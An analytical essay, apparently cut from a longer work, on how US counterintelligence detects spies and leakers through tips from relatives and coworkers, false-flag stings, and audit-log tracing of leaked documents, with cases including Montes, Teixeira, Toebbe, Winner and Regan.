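|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the suspect | Former wife | Wife | Online acquaintance |
| Delay after learning of it | About 16 years | Days | Days |
| Apparent motive | Resentment, guilt and a daughter's urging | Alarm at what she had found | Fear that the leaks would cost lives |
| What investigators already had | Nothing that pointed to Walker | A cooperating Russian and a sting under way | A published video, but no suspect |

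Mary Pitts's report confirmed a case that the FBI was already building against her husband, so she should not be credited with catching him. Lamo contributed more, because the authorities learned from him who had leaked a video of a helicopter attack and how much more she had taken. The Army knew about the video leak because WikiLeaks had published the video in April, but most of the other material was still unpublished.

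The delays probably depended more on what each person stood to lose than on how much they disapproved. Barbara Walker had four children with the man she was accusing and had accompanied him on spying trips. Lamo risked little beyond his reputation among hackers, many of whom despised him for informing.

Wives who found out and kept quiet appear in the record only if something else exposed their husbands. Neither Hanssen's wife nor Rosario Ames reported her husband, and Barbara Walker stayed silent for 16 years. These cases suggest that a spouse is a poor safeguard, even when she knows exactly what is happening.

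Many relatives also know nothing about the spying. Lucy Montes, whose sister Ana spied for Cuba inside American military intelligence, translated wiretaps for the FBI. She told The Tico Times that when a supervisor told her about Ana's arrest, she "believed it right away" because it explained a lot. She made sense of whatever she had noticed only after learning of the arrest.

### Pollard's package and Montes's opinions

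In the autumn of 1985, a coworker of Jonathan Pollard, the Navy analyst who spied for Israel, saw him leave the building with a package of classified material and told their superiors. His commander had already noticed that he was collecting papers on the Middle East, which was not his subject. Investigators questioned him in November, and the FBI arrested him three days later outside the Israeli embassy. Even this report came late, after he had taken a huge number of documents, but it described a specific act that investigators could check by watching his desk and opening his next package.

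Montes's colleague had much less evidence. Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and had worked for Cuban intelligence since before she joined the agency in 1985. On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles. In April, the colleague told DIA security officials he thought that Cuban intelligence, with Montes's help, had orchestrated events around the attack to influence American opinion.

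The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) lists the colleague's main reasons for reporting Montes, one of which is redacted in the public version. Montes had said she opposed American policy on Cuba. She had also arranged a meeting, held the day before the attack, at which government employees debriefed representatives of a Washington think tank that had just sent a delegation to Cuba. Two days later, someone from the think tank told the press that the United States shared the blame for the attack. The colleague had also heard that Montes took a phone call during the crisis, became agitated and left the Pentagon early. Montes said she had been exhausted.

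DIA investigator Scott Carmichael interviewed Montes that November, seven months after the report. At first she thought the interview was part of a routine clearance review. She relaxed when she realised it concerned the attack, and she answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting. Carmichael could not substantiate the allegation, and Montes kept her access.

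The colleague suspected the right person, but his facts would also have fitted an honest analyst who disliked the embargo and organised seminars. Carmichael mainly tested the colleague's theory about the attack. He could show that the meeting was legitimate, but that was little evidence of whether she was a spy.

### The second clue about Montes

By April 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the US government. It judged early on that the agent probably worked at the CIA. One important lead was that the agent had travelled to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the Air Force routinely destroyed the relevant flight records after six months.

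The case stalled, and an NSA analyst grew so frustrated that she tipped off the DIA, according to SPYSCAPE's *Ana Montes*, which draws on a book by the journalist Jim Popkin. In 2000 Carmichael compared the FBI's profile of the unknown agent with what he knew of Montes and gradually found that she fit it. The inspector general titled this part of the story "Serendipity". The Lexington Institute's *"True Believer" Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, a review of Carmichael's memoir, notes that both the profile and his clues remain secret.

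The FBI arrested Montes on 21 September 2001, more than five years after her colleague's report. Agents told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given information implicating her. That may be true, although interrogators have reason to exaggerate what they know. She pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence.

The 1996 report may have helped Carmichael remember Montes. Without it, he would have had only a profile and a whole agency to search. The FBI might also have reached her eventually, since an FBI supervisor told the inspector general that his agents were working through a list of leads and had not yet got that far. In either case, the colleague's suspicion became useful only when investigators could compare it with a clue from elsewhere. Investigators had also needed bank records and meeting dates to make use of the accusation against Ames.

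An unproven report is therefore worth keeping even after an inquiry finds nothing. But keeping a report is different from acting on it, and the file needs protection. If promotion boards considered every vague suspicion about an employee, colleagues would have good reason not to report one.

### Four incidents in Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets to an online chat group, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 15 years. He was a leaker, and no foreign service was running him, but his case shows unusually clearly what coworkers do with a suspicion. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

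| When | What people in the unit saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top-secret websites | They told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was writing on a note while viewing intelligence | They told him to shred it but never checked the note; two people wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing he seemed to know secrets he had no need to know | They ordered him to stop his research and wrote a second memo |
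| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | They wrote a third memo and gave security officials a much milder account |

The security officials never received the memos. The inspector general found that three people understood they had a duty to report and intentionally did not. Unit members feared that security officials might "overreact".

The inspector general estimates that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months, and the dates support this. The FBI believes that Teixeira began posting secrets as typed text in February 2022 and photographs of documents around January 2023. If security officials had cut off his access after the September 2022 incident, they would have prevented the photographs, but by then he had already been leaking for seven months.

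The unit's rules gave people excuses for not reporting. Some regulations allowed staff to report security incidents to their own supervisors, while others required them to go to a security official. The unit also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. This made it awkward to tell one of them that he was reading too much intelligence. Formal discipline for many members required coordination with another unit in Maryland, so supervisors tended to write informal memos instead.

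After the leak, inspectors collected feedback from 199 members of the wing the unit belonged to. Four in five considered the security training ineffective and wanted group discussions instead of a slot on a crowded annual training day. Members said they trusted coworkers with information without checking whether those coworkers needed it. People questioned after a scandal may be more willing than usual to blame their training, but the admission about trust is harder to dismiss because it reflects badly on them.

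The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Such punishment may encourage reporting elsewhere, but supervisors may also learn from it that a memo about a worrying subordinate can later be used as evidence against them.

### Why cleared staff keep quiet

PERSEREC, the centre behind Herbig's database, has studied this silence for more than two decades. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) examined how often people at 20 government agencies reported concerns about colleagues and what held them back, using answers from security managers and from focus groups with supervisors and coworkers. Agencies received very few reports, and staff were confused about what they were supposed to report. The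 paper proposed a short list of behaviours that everyone would have to report.

The confusion started with the reporting rules. *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, by Wood, Crawford and Lang, compared the relevant directives and executive orders to see where they overlapped, how specific they were and which took precedence. An employee with doubts about a coworker is unlikely to make that comparison.

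Experts interviewed by PERSEREC (2019) still wanted clearer policy on reporting. They also recommended training based on realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some thought that people who failed to report faced too few consequences. Four years later, the Air Force inspector general found the same unclear rules and distrust of security officials in a unit where these problems had done damage.

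Interviews like these are better for learning why people stay silent than how often they do. People in a focus group can say why they would hesitate to report a friend, but few will admit to having watched one steal secrets. Managers can count the reports they receive, but a low count might mean that staff are hiding things or that there was little to report. To tell which, researchers would need cases where they knew what colleagues had seen. Some spy cases provide this information. Clyde Conrad's Army colleagues, for example, kept quiet about his approaches, but we know about his case only because he was caught.

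*Supervisors as a Security Sensor*, by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, argues that supervisors know things about their staff that security departments have not managed to use, since most work on warning signs concerns computer activity. To get more and better reports from supervisors, MITRE has developed descriptions of risky behaviour tailored to particular jobs. These would have suited Teixeira's unit, where reading intelligence reports was odd for a computer technician but would have been normal for an analyst.

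### Tips that left no trace

Court files and official histories record the tips that helped catch spies. If the supervisor had skipped Barbara Walker's file in the quarterly check, her interview might still be filed away in Boston, and no researcher would count it as a missed warning. Nobody knows how many similar reports the FBI filed and forgot, or how many of those were true.

*Treasonous Tides* (Ruder, 2025) examines more than 50 espionage cases affecting the US Navy between 1898 and 2010, and reports that sensitive counterintelligence information shared by other organisations alerted the Navy to more than half of its traitors. This figure describes how the Navy found out, which may differ from how anyone first found out. It therefore does not necessarily mean that relatives and coworkers mattered less, or support the claim that foreign sources expose about half of American spies. In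 Walker's case, the FBI brought in the Navy's investigators after learning of him from his former wife.

Official inquiries have the opposite bias because they search for warnings only in the known spy's past, as in the Ames case. When the Air Force inspector general reports four incidents involving Teixeira, a reader cannot tell how many other technicians in the unit had browsed intelligence out of curiosity. Teixeira kept going after two orders to stop, which is better evidence than the browsing itself because fewer innocent people would have done so.

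### The cost of false reports

More reporting also means more accusations against innocent people. The cases of Brian Kelley and the CIA officer whose spouse had inherited money show what can happen to someone innocent once investigators have a name, although no malicious colleague accused either of them. Employees who have watched such a case may stop talking to security officials or to one another.

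Malice is also a problem. The inspector general's report on Montes mentions a warning about her that a DIA investigator traced to an employee on loan to the FBI. The investigator concluded that the employee simply disliked her. Most of the details are withheld from the public version. Dislike was a fair reason to treat the warning with caution, as Barbara Walker's bitterness had been, but both suspects were spies.

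Several American agencies have tried to reduce both false accusations and failures to report by asking staff to rely less on their own judgment. *Personnel Security*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists serious behaviours that staff can recognise with little or no speculation and should report at once. *Reporting the Threat*, from the Pentagon's security agency (DCSA) and the national counterintelligence centre, includes unauthorised copying and keeping classified papers at home among the behaviours to report. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service's leaflet *Espionage* tells staff not to act as "armchair security officers or psychologists" and not to investigate suspicions themselves.

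A calculation with invented numbers shows why a narrow list might help. Suppose an agency has 20,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and can properly investigate 50 reports a year. Under a broad rule, staff report 2 per cent of honest colleagues and have a 50 per cent chance of reporting each spy. Under a narrow rule, they report only 0.1 per cent of honest colleagues, but the chance of reporting each spy falls to 30 per cent.

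| | Report anything odd | Report listed acts only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people reported | 400 | 20 |
| Spies reported, on average | 1 | 0.6 |
| Spies among the reports investigated, on average | About 0.12 | 0.6 |

The broad rule produces more reports about spies, but investigators have time for only one report in eight. If they choose at random, they will usually miss a report about a spy. Under the narrow rule, 380 fewer innocent people are reported, and investigators find about five times as many spies. Investigators don't choose at random, and if they were good at picking out the serious reports, the narrow rule's advantage would shrink or even reverse. The Hyannis agent's decision on Barbara Walker is a reason not to rely on investigators to pick out the serious reports.

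Narrow rules work best against people who break them visibly. They would have covered Pollard's package and Teixeira's note-taking. Montes would have been harder to catch, because she memorised documents at her desk and typed up the contents at home, so her colleagues had no forbidden act to see. The DCSA list also includes volunteering for extra duties to gain access to more secrets. Montes did this, but to a colleague it looks like ambition. A rule broad enough to catch her would also lead to reports on many hard-working analysts. But if the rule had excluded doubts like her colleague's, Carmichael would not have had the report he remembered four years later. One compromise is to require reports of listed acts and allow reports of other concerns, with a higher standard for investigating those.

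An agency can be ready to suspect its own staff without destroying trust. *Spy Hunters in a High-Trust Society* (Ingesson, 2024) examines Sweden in the 1980s, where counterintelligence officers were willing to suspect even senior members of their own service. Swedes trusted their security service and willingly helped it, and Sweden detected some recruitment attempts early. American agencies in the same years were reluctant to suspect their own people, as the FBI was during the hunt that ended with Hanssen. Ingesson looks for an explanation in national and organisational culture. Recent experience may also have mattered, since in 1979 Sweden had convicted Stig Bergling, a former officer of its own security service, of spying for the Soviet Union. The experience of one small country cannot show that suspicion is harmless, but people may accept it more easily when it applies to senior staff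 as well as to junior staff with odd opinions.

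## Stings, intercepted offers and would-be spies' mistakes

Would-be spies sometimes supply the first lead themselves by offering secrets to a foreign government in a way that lets the FBI find out. Of the Americans on Herbig's list who began spying after 1990, 60 per cent volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy.

### How an offer reaches the FBI

The FBI watches known foreign intelligence officers and the embassies of hostile states, and many people suspect it also monitors some of their calls and mail. Taylor and Snow count at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets. FBI agents then met each of them, bought the material and arrested them.

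Daniel Richardson was a tank instructor whom the Army demoted to running a tool room in August 1987 because he was always late. Soon afterwards he called the Soviet embassy. The FBI intercepted the call, and he gave a training manual and circuitry from an M-1 tank to agents posing as KGB officers. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was in serious financial trouble and explained that he had chosen espionage because "I didn't have the foggiest idea of how to rob a bank". He offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he took for a KGB agent. The man worked for the FBI, and Cavanagh received a life sentence in May 1985.

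Other volunteers failed even to deliver their offers. One threw a package of secrets over the wall of the Soviet embassy in Washington with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took it away. Robert Haguewood, another would-be seller, confided in an off-duty policeman in a bar.

The FBI met the volunteer "in every case" that Taylor and Snow counted, but it did not stop Ronald Pelton, who called the same embassy in 1980, or Aldrich Ames, who left his letter there in 1985. If those were the only two failures, the FBI stopped about 16 volunteers out of 18. If another 14 got through and were never found, it stopped half. Some volunteers avoided the Washington embassy, such as William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee who sold a classified document to the Soviet embassy in Greece.

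A foreign government may also report an offer to the Americans. This is how the FBI learned of both Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch.

### How a false-flag sting works

An intercepted offer is rarely enough evidence for a trial. The sender may be anonymous, and a letter doesn't prove that he has secrets or would hand them over. To get more evidence, investigators can use a false-flag sting, in which an undercover agent replies while posing as a representative of the foreign government.

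The agent first has to convince the volunteer that the reply is genuine. The agent then asks for a sample so that experts can check whether it is secret. Payment encourages the volunteer to continue, and accepting it is evidence of his intent. Agents watch the deliveries to see who makes them, and usually arrest the suspect just after one.

### Jonathan and Diana Toebbe

In *Criminal Complaint* (2021), the FBI agent Van Tromp describes a sting against Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and his wife Diana, a teacher. On 1 April 2020 Toebbe posted a package of Navy documents to a foreign government, which Van Tromp does not name but ClearanceJobs identifies as Brazil. The package included a memory card with instructions for replying by encrypted email, and a letter asking the recipients to forward everything to their military intelligence agency. The FBI's representative in that country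 obtained the package on 20 December, more than eight months later.

On 26 December an undercover agent calling himself Bob wrote to the sender, who used the name Alice. Alice replied in February. He refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom. When the agent suggested a dead drop, Alice objected that someone could be watching the site, that banknotes had serial numbers and that a package might contain a tracking device. He proposed uploading the files to anonymous online storage. In April he wrote, correctly, that he might be dealing with "an adversary who has intercepted my first message".

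Alice then proposed a test. He would visit Washington over the Memorial Day weekend, and the foreign government could prove its identity by displaying a signal on its building. The FBI arranged a signal at a location associated with the country on 29 and 30 May, and the next day Alice wrote that he was satisfied and revealed that he lived near Baltimore. The Week's *FBI sting to catch Navy spy was apparently aided* infers that the country helped the FBI. Alice's test could show that his correspondent had access to the building, but not that the foreign government was keeping his offer secret from the Americans.

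The FBI paid Toebbe $10,000 on 10 June. On 26 June agents watched him leave a memory card, hidden inside half a peanut butter sandwich, at a dead drop in West Virginia. Diana stood about a metre away and appeared to be keeping watch. After the FBI paid him another $20,000, he sent the password. A Navy expert found that the card held restricted information about the reactors of Virginia-class submarines.

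Toebbe made two more deliveries that summer, hiding the cards in a sticking-plaster wrapper and a chewing-gum packet. The FBI arrested the couple on 9 October 2021, after he left another card in West Virginia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Both pleaded guilty the following year and went to prison.

Toebbe sent his emails through an anonymising network and public wifi, and he left his phone at home on one late-night trip. He was less careful with the package, which had a return address in Pittsburgh, near a Navy reactor laboratory where he had worked. That address could have helped investigators shorten a list of people with access to the documents, but Van Tromp first mentions him by name at the June drop, so agents probably identified him by watching him arrive. If the FBI had accepted his offer to upload the files, it might have received the secrets without learning who sent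 them.

He also knew how stings worked. In July he wrote that American security forces might use $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never hand over $100,000, and that his correspondent's generosity so far was what he would expect from someone trying to entrap him. In the same letter he offered the rest of his documents for $5 million. The FBI's next payment, $70,000 in August, brought the total to about $100,000. News reports about stings did not stop Toebbe, though perhaps they deter other would-be spies, who would not appear in court records.

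### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, where he helped monitor users of the agency's computer systems, including employees under secret investigation (Anderson, 2025, *Spy-catcher saw "stupid" tech errors others made*). In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offering classified information because he disagreed with the Trump administration. Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* reports that he also advertised his "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity". American officials have not named the country, but ClearanceJobs cites a Washington Post report that it was Germany.

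Once the FBI had the email, Laatsch was easy to identify. Anderson lists four mistakes:

| What Laatsch did | What it gave away |
|---|---|
| Attached photographs of two identity cards with his name and face blacked out | Other details on one card identified him |
| Opened a new email account for the offer | On its first day it received a message from an account with his name in the address |
| Registered that older account truthfully | His full name, date of birth and phone number |
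| Used both accounts from the same internet address | The address led to his home |

The FBI therefore knew who he was before its undercover agent first wrote to him, as ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* confirms from court records. The FBI needed the sting to prove that he would deliver classified information.

In late April Laatsch spent about three days copying documents by hand from his classified computer. He wrote that many of them took 40 to 60 minutes each. He carried the notes out in his socks and under his lunch while the agency's cameras filmed him. The footage doesn't show that routine monitoring would have caught him, because someone may have installed the cameras specifically to watch him.

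On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. A week later he asked for citizenship of the foreign country and said he did not need money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. On 14 May the agent invited him to send more. He spent much of the next two weeks copying more material, then sat at a picnic table with a laptop and transferred over 20 documents. The FBI arrested him on 29 May.

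*Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that no foreign government received any of the material. Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces up to life in prison. His sentencing is set for 27 January 2027.

On 10 May, about two months after the FBI began investigating him, Laatsch wrote to the undercover agent that his agency could hardly open a case on him without his noticing, because it would first have to change his computer permissions. He may have been right about the agency's own systems, but the first lead came from the people he had written to, and the FBI was investigating from outside the agency.

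### Victor Manuel Rocha

Victor Manuel Rocha was a retired American ambassador who had secretly worked for Cuba for about four decades. He joined the State Department in 1981, spent a year on the National Security Council, where his responsibilities included Cuba, and served for two years at the American mission in Havana. He was ambassador to Bolivia until 2002, and later advised the commander of US forces in the region that includes Cuba.

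*Criminal Complaint* (Haley, 2023) states that the FBI received information before November 2022 that Rocha was a Cuban agent, but does not disclose the source. On 15 November an undercover FBI employee messaged Rocha, posing as "Miguel", a representative of Rocha's friends in Havana. In a phone call that day, Miguel mentioned Rocha's time in Chile, where Rocha had lived around 1973.

They met the next morning outside a church in Miami. Rocha had taken a roundabout route and stopped to watch the meeting place from a distance. He led Miguel to a cheap food court where he thought nobody would recognise him, and said he had worked for Cuba for almost 40 years. The FBI recorded the conversation.

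Like Toebbe, Rocha saw the danger and went ahead. He told Miguel that real Cuban contacts never said "Havana", and that a traitor might also know about Chile. Yet Miguel's mention of Chile had made Rocha trust him. They met three times. On 1 December 2023 Rocha denied to State Department security officers that he had met Miguel, and the FBI arrested him the same day, according to the University of Navarra's *Embajador de EEUU y espía para Cuba*. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years.

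According to The Alpena News' *U.S. diplomat charged for spying on Cuba's behalf* (2023), the charges relied largely on what Rocha had told Miguel. Rocha's evasive route and his later denial make it unlikely that he was simply boasting to a supposed comrade. The sting produced the proof against him but did not first identify him as a suspect. The FBI used stings in much the same way against Robert Lipka and Earl Pitts, whom it already suspected.

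### The entrapment objection

A critic of stings could argue that the government is creating the crime. Left alone, a resentful employee might write one foolish letter and never find a buyer. If an undercover agent answers warmly, pays him and asks for more, he could end up committing an offence that carries a life sentence.

Under American federal law, agents may give someone an opportunity to commit a crime. If they go further and induce the crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before the agents approached him. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Nebraska farmer who had ordered illegal pornography by post. Government agents had written to him under false names for more than two years, and prosecutors could not show that he had been ready to break the law before the letters began.

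Volunteers are unlikely to pass this test. Toebbe had mailed Navy documents abroad almost nine months before the FBI first wrote to him, and Laatsch had made his offer in writing. They can be convicted even though their secrets went only to the FBI, because the law covers attempts. The FBI approached Rocha first, but prosecutors charged him with working for Cuba since 1981, and the entrapment defence applies to crimes that agents induce, not to earlier crimes that a suspect admits to them. The defence would matter more if a sting tempted someone who had offered nothing, as the FBI tried to do with Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer.

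The critic has a stronger case against prolonging a sting. The FBI had Laatsch's name and his first delivery by 1 May, yet it asked for more and let him carry secrets out of the building for another two weeks. But a second delivery makes it harder for a suspect to claim that the first was impulsive. Waiting can also expose accomplices. When the undercover agent asked Toebbe whether he was working alone, Toebbe replied that one other person knew.

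### Whom stings reach

The three later cases fit the stages of detection differently:

| | Toebbe | Laatsch | Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lead | The foreign government's copy of his offer | The foreign government's copy of his offer | Undisclosed information |
| Identification | Probably at the first dead drop | Identity card and email accounts | Before the sting |
| Proof | Four deliveries to the FBI | Two deliveries to the FBI | Recorded admissions |

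Only the sting against Toebbe seems to have identified anyone, and he had made the first approach. Watching for offers does little to find the 40 per cent of recent spies who were recruited, because they did not need to approach an embassy. It also misses volunteers whose offers reach a willing buyer unnoticed, such as John Walker, Ames and Robert Hanssen, whose offers Moscow accepted.

Toebbe and Laatsch made this less likely by writing to friendly governments. ClearanceJobs notes that the damage could have been far greater if they had chosen a country that wanted the secrets. Choosing a hostile country doesn't guarantee success either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* reports that Jareh Dalke, who worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022, admitted six attempts to send secrets to a supposed Russian agent who actually worked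 for the FBI.

Each successful sting against a volunteer adds a quick arrest to the databases, so the recorded share of spies stopped at their first attempt can rise even if investigators get no better at finding established ones. A quick arrest may also come long after the theft began. Toebbe would count as caught at his first attempt to sell, but he wrote that he had spent several years smuggling documents past security checkpoints, a few pages at a time. He and Diana had learned the warning signs of an insider threat and "made very sure not to display even a single one". Officials had renewed his top-secret clearance a week before he posted the package.

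## Computer logs and the tracing of leaked documents

The FBI caught Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch because the governments they wrote to passed on their offers. In other cases, investigators start with a secret document that has turned up in a newspaper, on a messaging app or in a foreign consulate, and have to work out who took it.

### From a document to a name

Investigators establish exactly which document leaked and when it was issued. They use audit logs to list everyone who opened it between that date and the day it surfaced. The list of people who printed it is usually much shorter. If a second document has leaked, they make the same lists for it and look for people who appear on the lists for both documents. They check the remaining people against other records, such as phone calls, emails to the newspaper that published the leak, and entry-badge times.

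Flaws in the leaked copy can also point to one person. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's system administrator, with unlawfully keeping secret documents. Johnson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, alleges that Perez-Lugones pasted a cropped screenshot of a top-secret report into a blank document and printed it. The cropping made one of the report's four closing bullet points illegible, and three days later the Washington Post quoted the other three.

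Suppose 40,000 people at an agency have access to a database, and three reports from it appear in the press. The logs show that 2,000 people, or one in 20, opened each report. If opening one report makes a person no more or less likely to open another, about 100 innocent people will have opened both the first and second reports, and about five will have opened all three. Comparing the lists therefore leaves about five innocent people and the leaker.

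In practice, people who work on the same subject read the same reports. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 specialise in the subject of all three, and each of them opens 80 per cent of the reports on it. Each report still has 2,000 readers, but the list shrinks more slowly:

| Reports compared | Innocent people left if reading habits are unrelated | Innocent people left if 200 are specialists |
|---|---|---|
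| One | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two | 100 | About 213 |
| Three | 5 | About 106 |

Nearly all of the 106 are specialists. A fourth leaked report on their subject would clear only about a fifth of them, but one on an unrelated subject might leave only about five suspects.

### When the comparison misleads

The method tends to cast suspicion on the people whose jobs require them to read the most. The FBI made a similar mistake when it suspected Brian Kelley partly because he seemed to know more than anyone else about several compromised cases.

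Searching the logs for people who opened every leaked report can also fail if there are two leakers. If one gave a reporter two reports and the other gave him a third, it may be that neither leaker opened all three, in which case anyone who did is innocent. Counting how many of the leaked reports each person opened is therefore safer than clearing everyone who missed one.

A log can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In 2025, prosecutors charged Ashley Tellis, a foreign policy scholar and government adviser, over classified documents. The Miami Herald reported that, according to an affidavit, cameras filmed him having a coworker print classified documents for him. Tellis's lawyers said they would contest the allegations. If the account is right, a print log would show only the coworker's name.

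### Reality Winner

Reality Winner was a contractor at an NSA facility in Georgia. On 9 May 2017 she printed a four-day-old top-secret report and later mailed it to The Intercept, an online news outlet. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes how investigators found her.

On 30 May the outlet told the agency about its planned story and gave it a copy of the report. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An audit showed that six people had printed the report. The agency examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to an FBI agent at her home that she had taken the report and mailed it. She pleaded guilty the following year and received 63 months in prison.

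Business Insider's *How federal authorities found the alleged NSA leaker Reality Leigh Winner* reports that the email that singled her out was a request for podcast transcripts. The article also says she emailed the document itself, which contradicts her admission in the affidavit. Any listener might have requested transcripts, so the email was weak evidence, but it was enough to suggest which of six people to interview first. If one employee in 50 had emailed the outlet at some time, the chance that any of the five innocent people had done so would be only about 10 per cent. But among 2,000 readers of the document, the same check would turn up about 40 people.

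Her use of the agency's system was more revealing. The search-warrant affidavit, quoted in emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing*, says she found the report by searching for particular terms and printed no other intelligence report that month. Someone who printed reports as part of her job would probably have printed more than one.

The investigation took only four days largely because the outlet had handed over a copy. If the outlet had only described the report, the agency would not have seen the creases that suggested a printout and might have had to start with everyone who had opened the file.

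### Brian Regan's spelling

Investigators can trace a leaked document that was never published if they obtain a copy. Brian Regan was an Air Force sergeant at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs American spy satellites. *The spy who couldn't spell* (Bhattacharjee, 2016) recounts how an informant at the Libyan consulate in New York gave the FBI three envelopes from an anonymous sender, later identified as Regan. One contained a coded letter offering secrets, and the other two explained how to decode it. Each envelope also held the same 23 pages of government documents.

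The sender had opened an email account for replies and used it from public libraries. The FBI agent Steven Carr mapped the libraries and found them clustered around two Maryland towns where many NSA employees lived, so he at first wrongly guessed that the sender worked for the NSA. The sender, Regan, did live in one of those towns, but he worked in Virginia.

The documents themselves were more useful, because someone had printed them from Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal web, and parts of the header and footer survived on one or two pages. According to Spyscape's *The Spy Who Couldn't Spell*, investigators used these to work out when someone had opened the pages, then used server records to identify two computers at the NRO. Staff there had meanwhile searched personnel files for someone who fitted the letter, and had found a recently retired man who had some training in codes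 and spelled badly. Regan was the person who had access to both computers.

Carr, in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Search Warrant*, lists further matches:

| In the package | What matched Regan |
|---|---|
| A CIA report, printed eight days after its issue | Someone opened it from his office at 8.52 that evening; his badge had opened the suite at 1.55 p.m., and his passcode set the alarm at 1.15 a.m. |
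| A paper written for a 1997 course in Colorado | He was one of two NRO staff who attended, and the one designated to receive its classified material |
| The contents page of an intelligence manual | A copy with his name on it was behind his former desk |
| Spelling errors in the messages | Documents typed on his office computer contained the same errors |

The computer record showed only which machine someone had used, but the badge and alarm records suggested that Regan was in the office at the time. Tracing the course paper required no computer log, because an attendance list reduced the suspects to two.

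The FBI let Regan return to the NRO as a contractor and filmed him taking notes from secret files. It arrested him at Dulles airport in August 2001, as he was about to fly to Zurich, and he later received a life sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Has No Proof Spy Letters Sent* reports that an FBI agent testified at the trial that the government had no evidence Regan had ever sent the letters he wrote to Iraqi and Libyan leaders. This is hard to reconcile with the story of the envelopes, though the agent may have meant other letters, or prosecutors may have been protecting the informant.

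The NRO could have noticed Regan much earlier. From 1999 he browsed files far outside his duties and typed searches such as "Top Secret Libya", sometimes misspelling the country. He helped maintain a web page on Intelink, so spending hours there did not look odd. Building staff once drilled open a locked cupboard, found hundreds of his printouts and returned them to him. By July 2000 he had taken home more than 20,000 pages, mostly in a gym bag. The logs that later helped convict him already existed, but nobody had a reason to look at them until the envelopes arrived.

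### Asif Rahman

On 17 October 2024 a pro-Iranian Telegram channel posted two secret American documents about Israel's preparations to attack Iran. Iran International reported that the documents were dated 15 and 16 October. Less than four weeks later the FBI arrested Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst posted to Cambodia.

The Intercept's *Israel Delayed Its Attack on Iran Due to CIA Leak, Prosecutors Allege* (2024) quotes prosecutors on how he was identified from the logs. Only one user in the US government had opened both documents in the format that appeared online, had done so before they were posted, and had printed both. It helped that the documents leaked soon after their release, because many of their eventual readers would not yet have opened them. The prosecutors' statement does not give the number of people who met all but one of these conditions, which would show how much the identification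 depended on each.

Three days after the leak, Rahman deleted 1.5 gigabytes of classified data, but the government still had its record of what he had opened and printed. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three years and one month, according to the Department of Justice.

He also admitted copying and distributing secrets on other occasions. The public still doesn't know how many other documents he leaked, or to whom (The Intercept, 2025). Nothing public suggests that any of those leaks led investigators to him before the Telegram post.

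### The allegations against Ian Brinksman

On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor, and charged him with passing secrets to a journalist he was in a relationship with. He has not been convicted. *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that a judge released him on bail with GPS monitoring later that month.

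Brinksman's arrest followed a referral from the CIA, the agency's director said in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), but he did not say what prompted it. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarises the FBI's affidavit, which matches five articles in the journalist's online newsletter to five classified reports. Investigators checked who had opened the reports and who had visited the newsletter from Brinksman's workplace. At most six people there had visited the newsletter between March and October, and investigators identified only Brinksman as having opened all five reports and all five articles.

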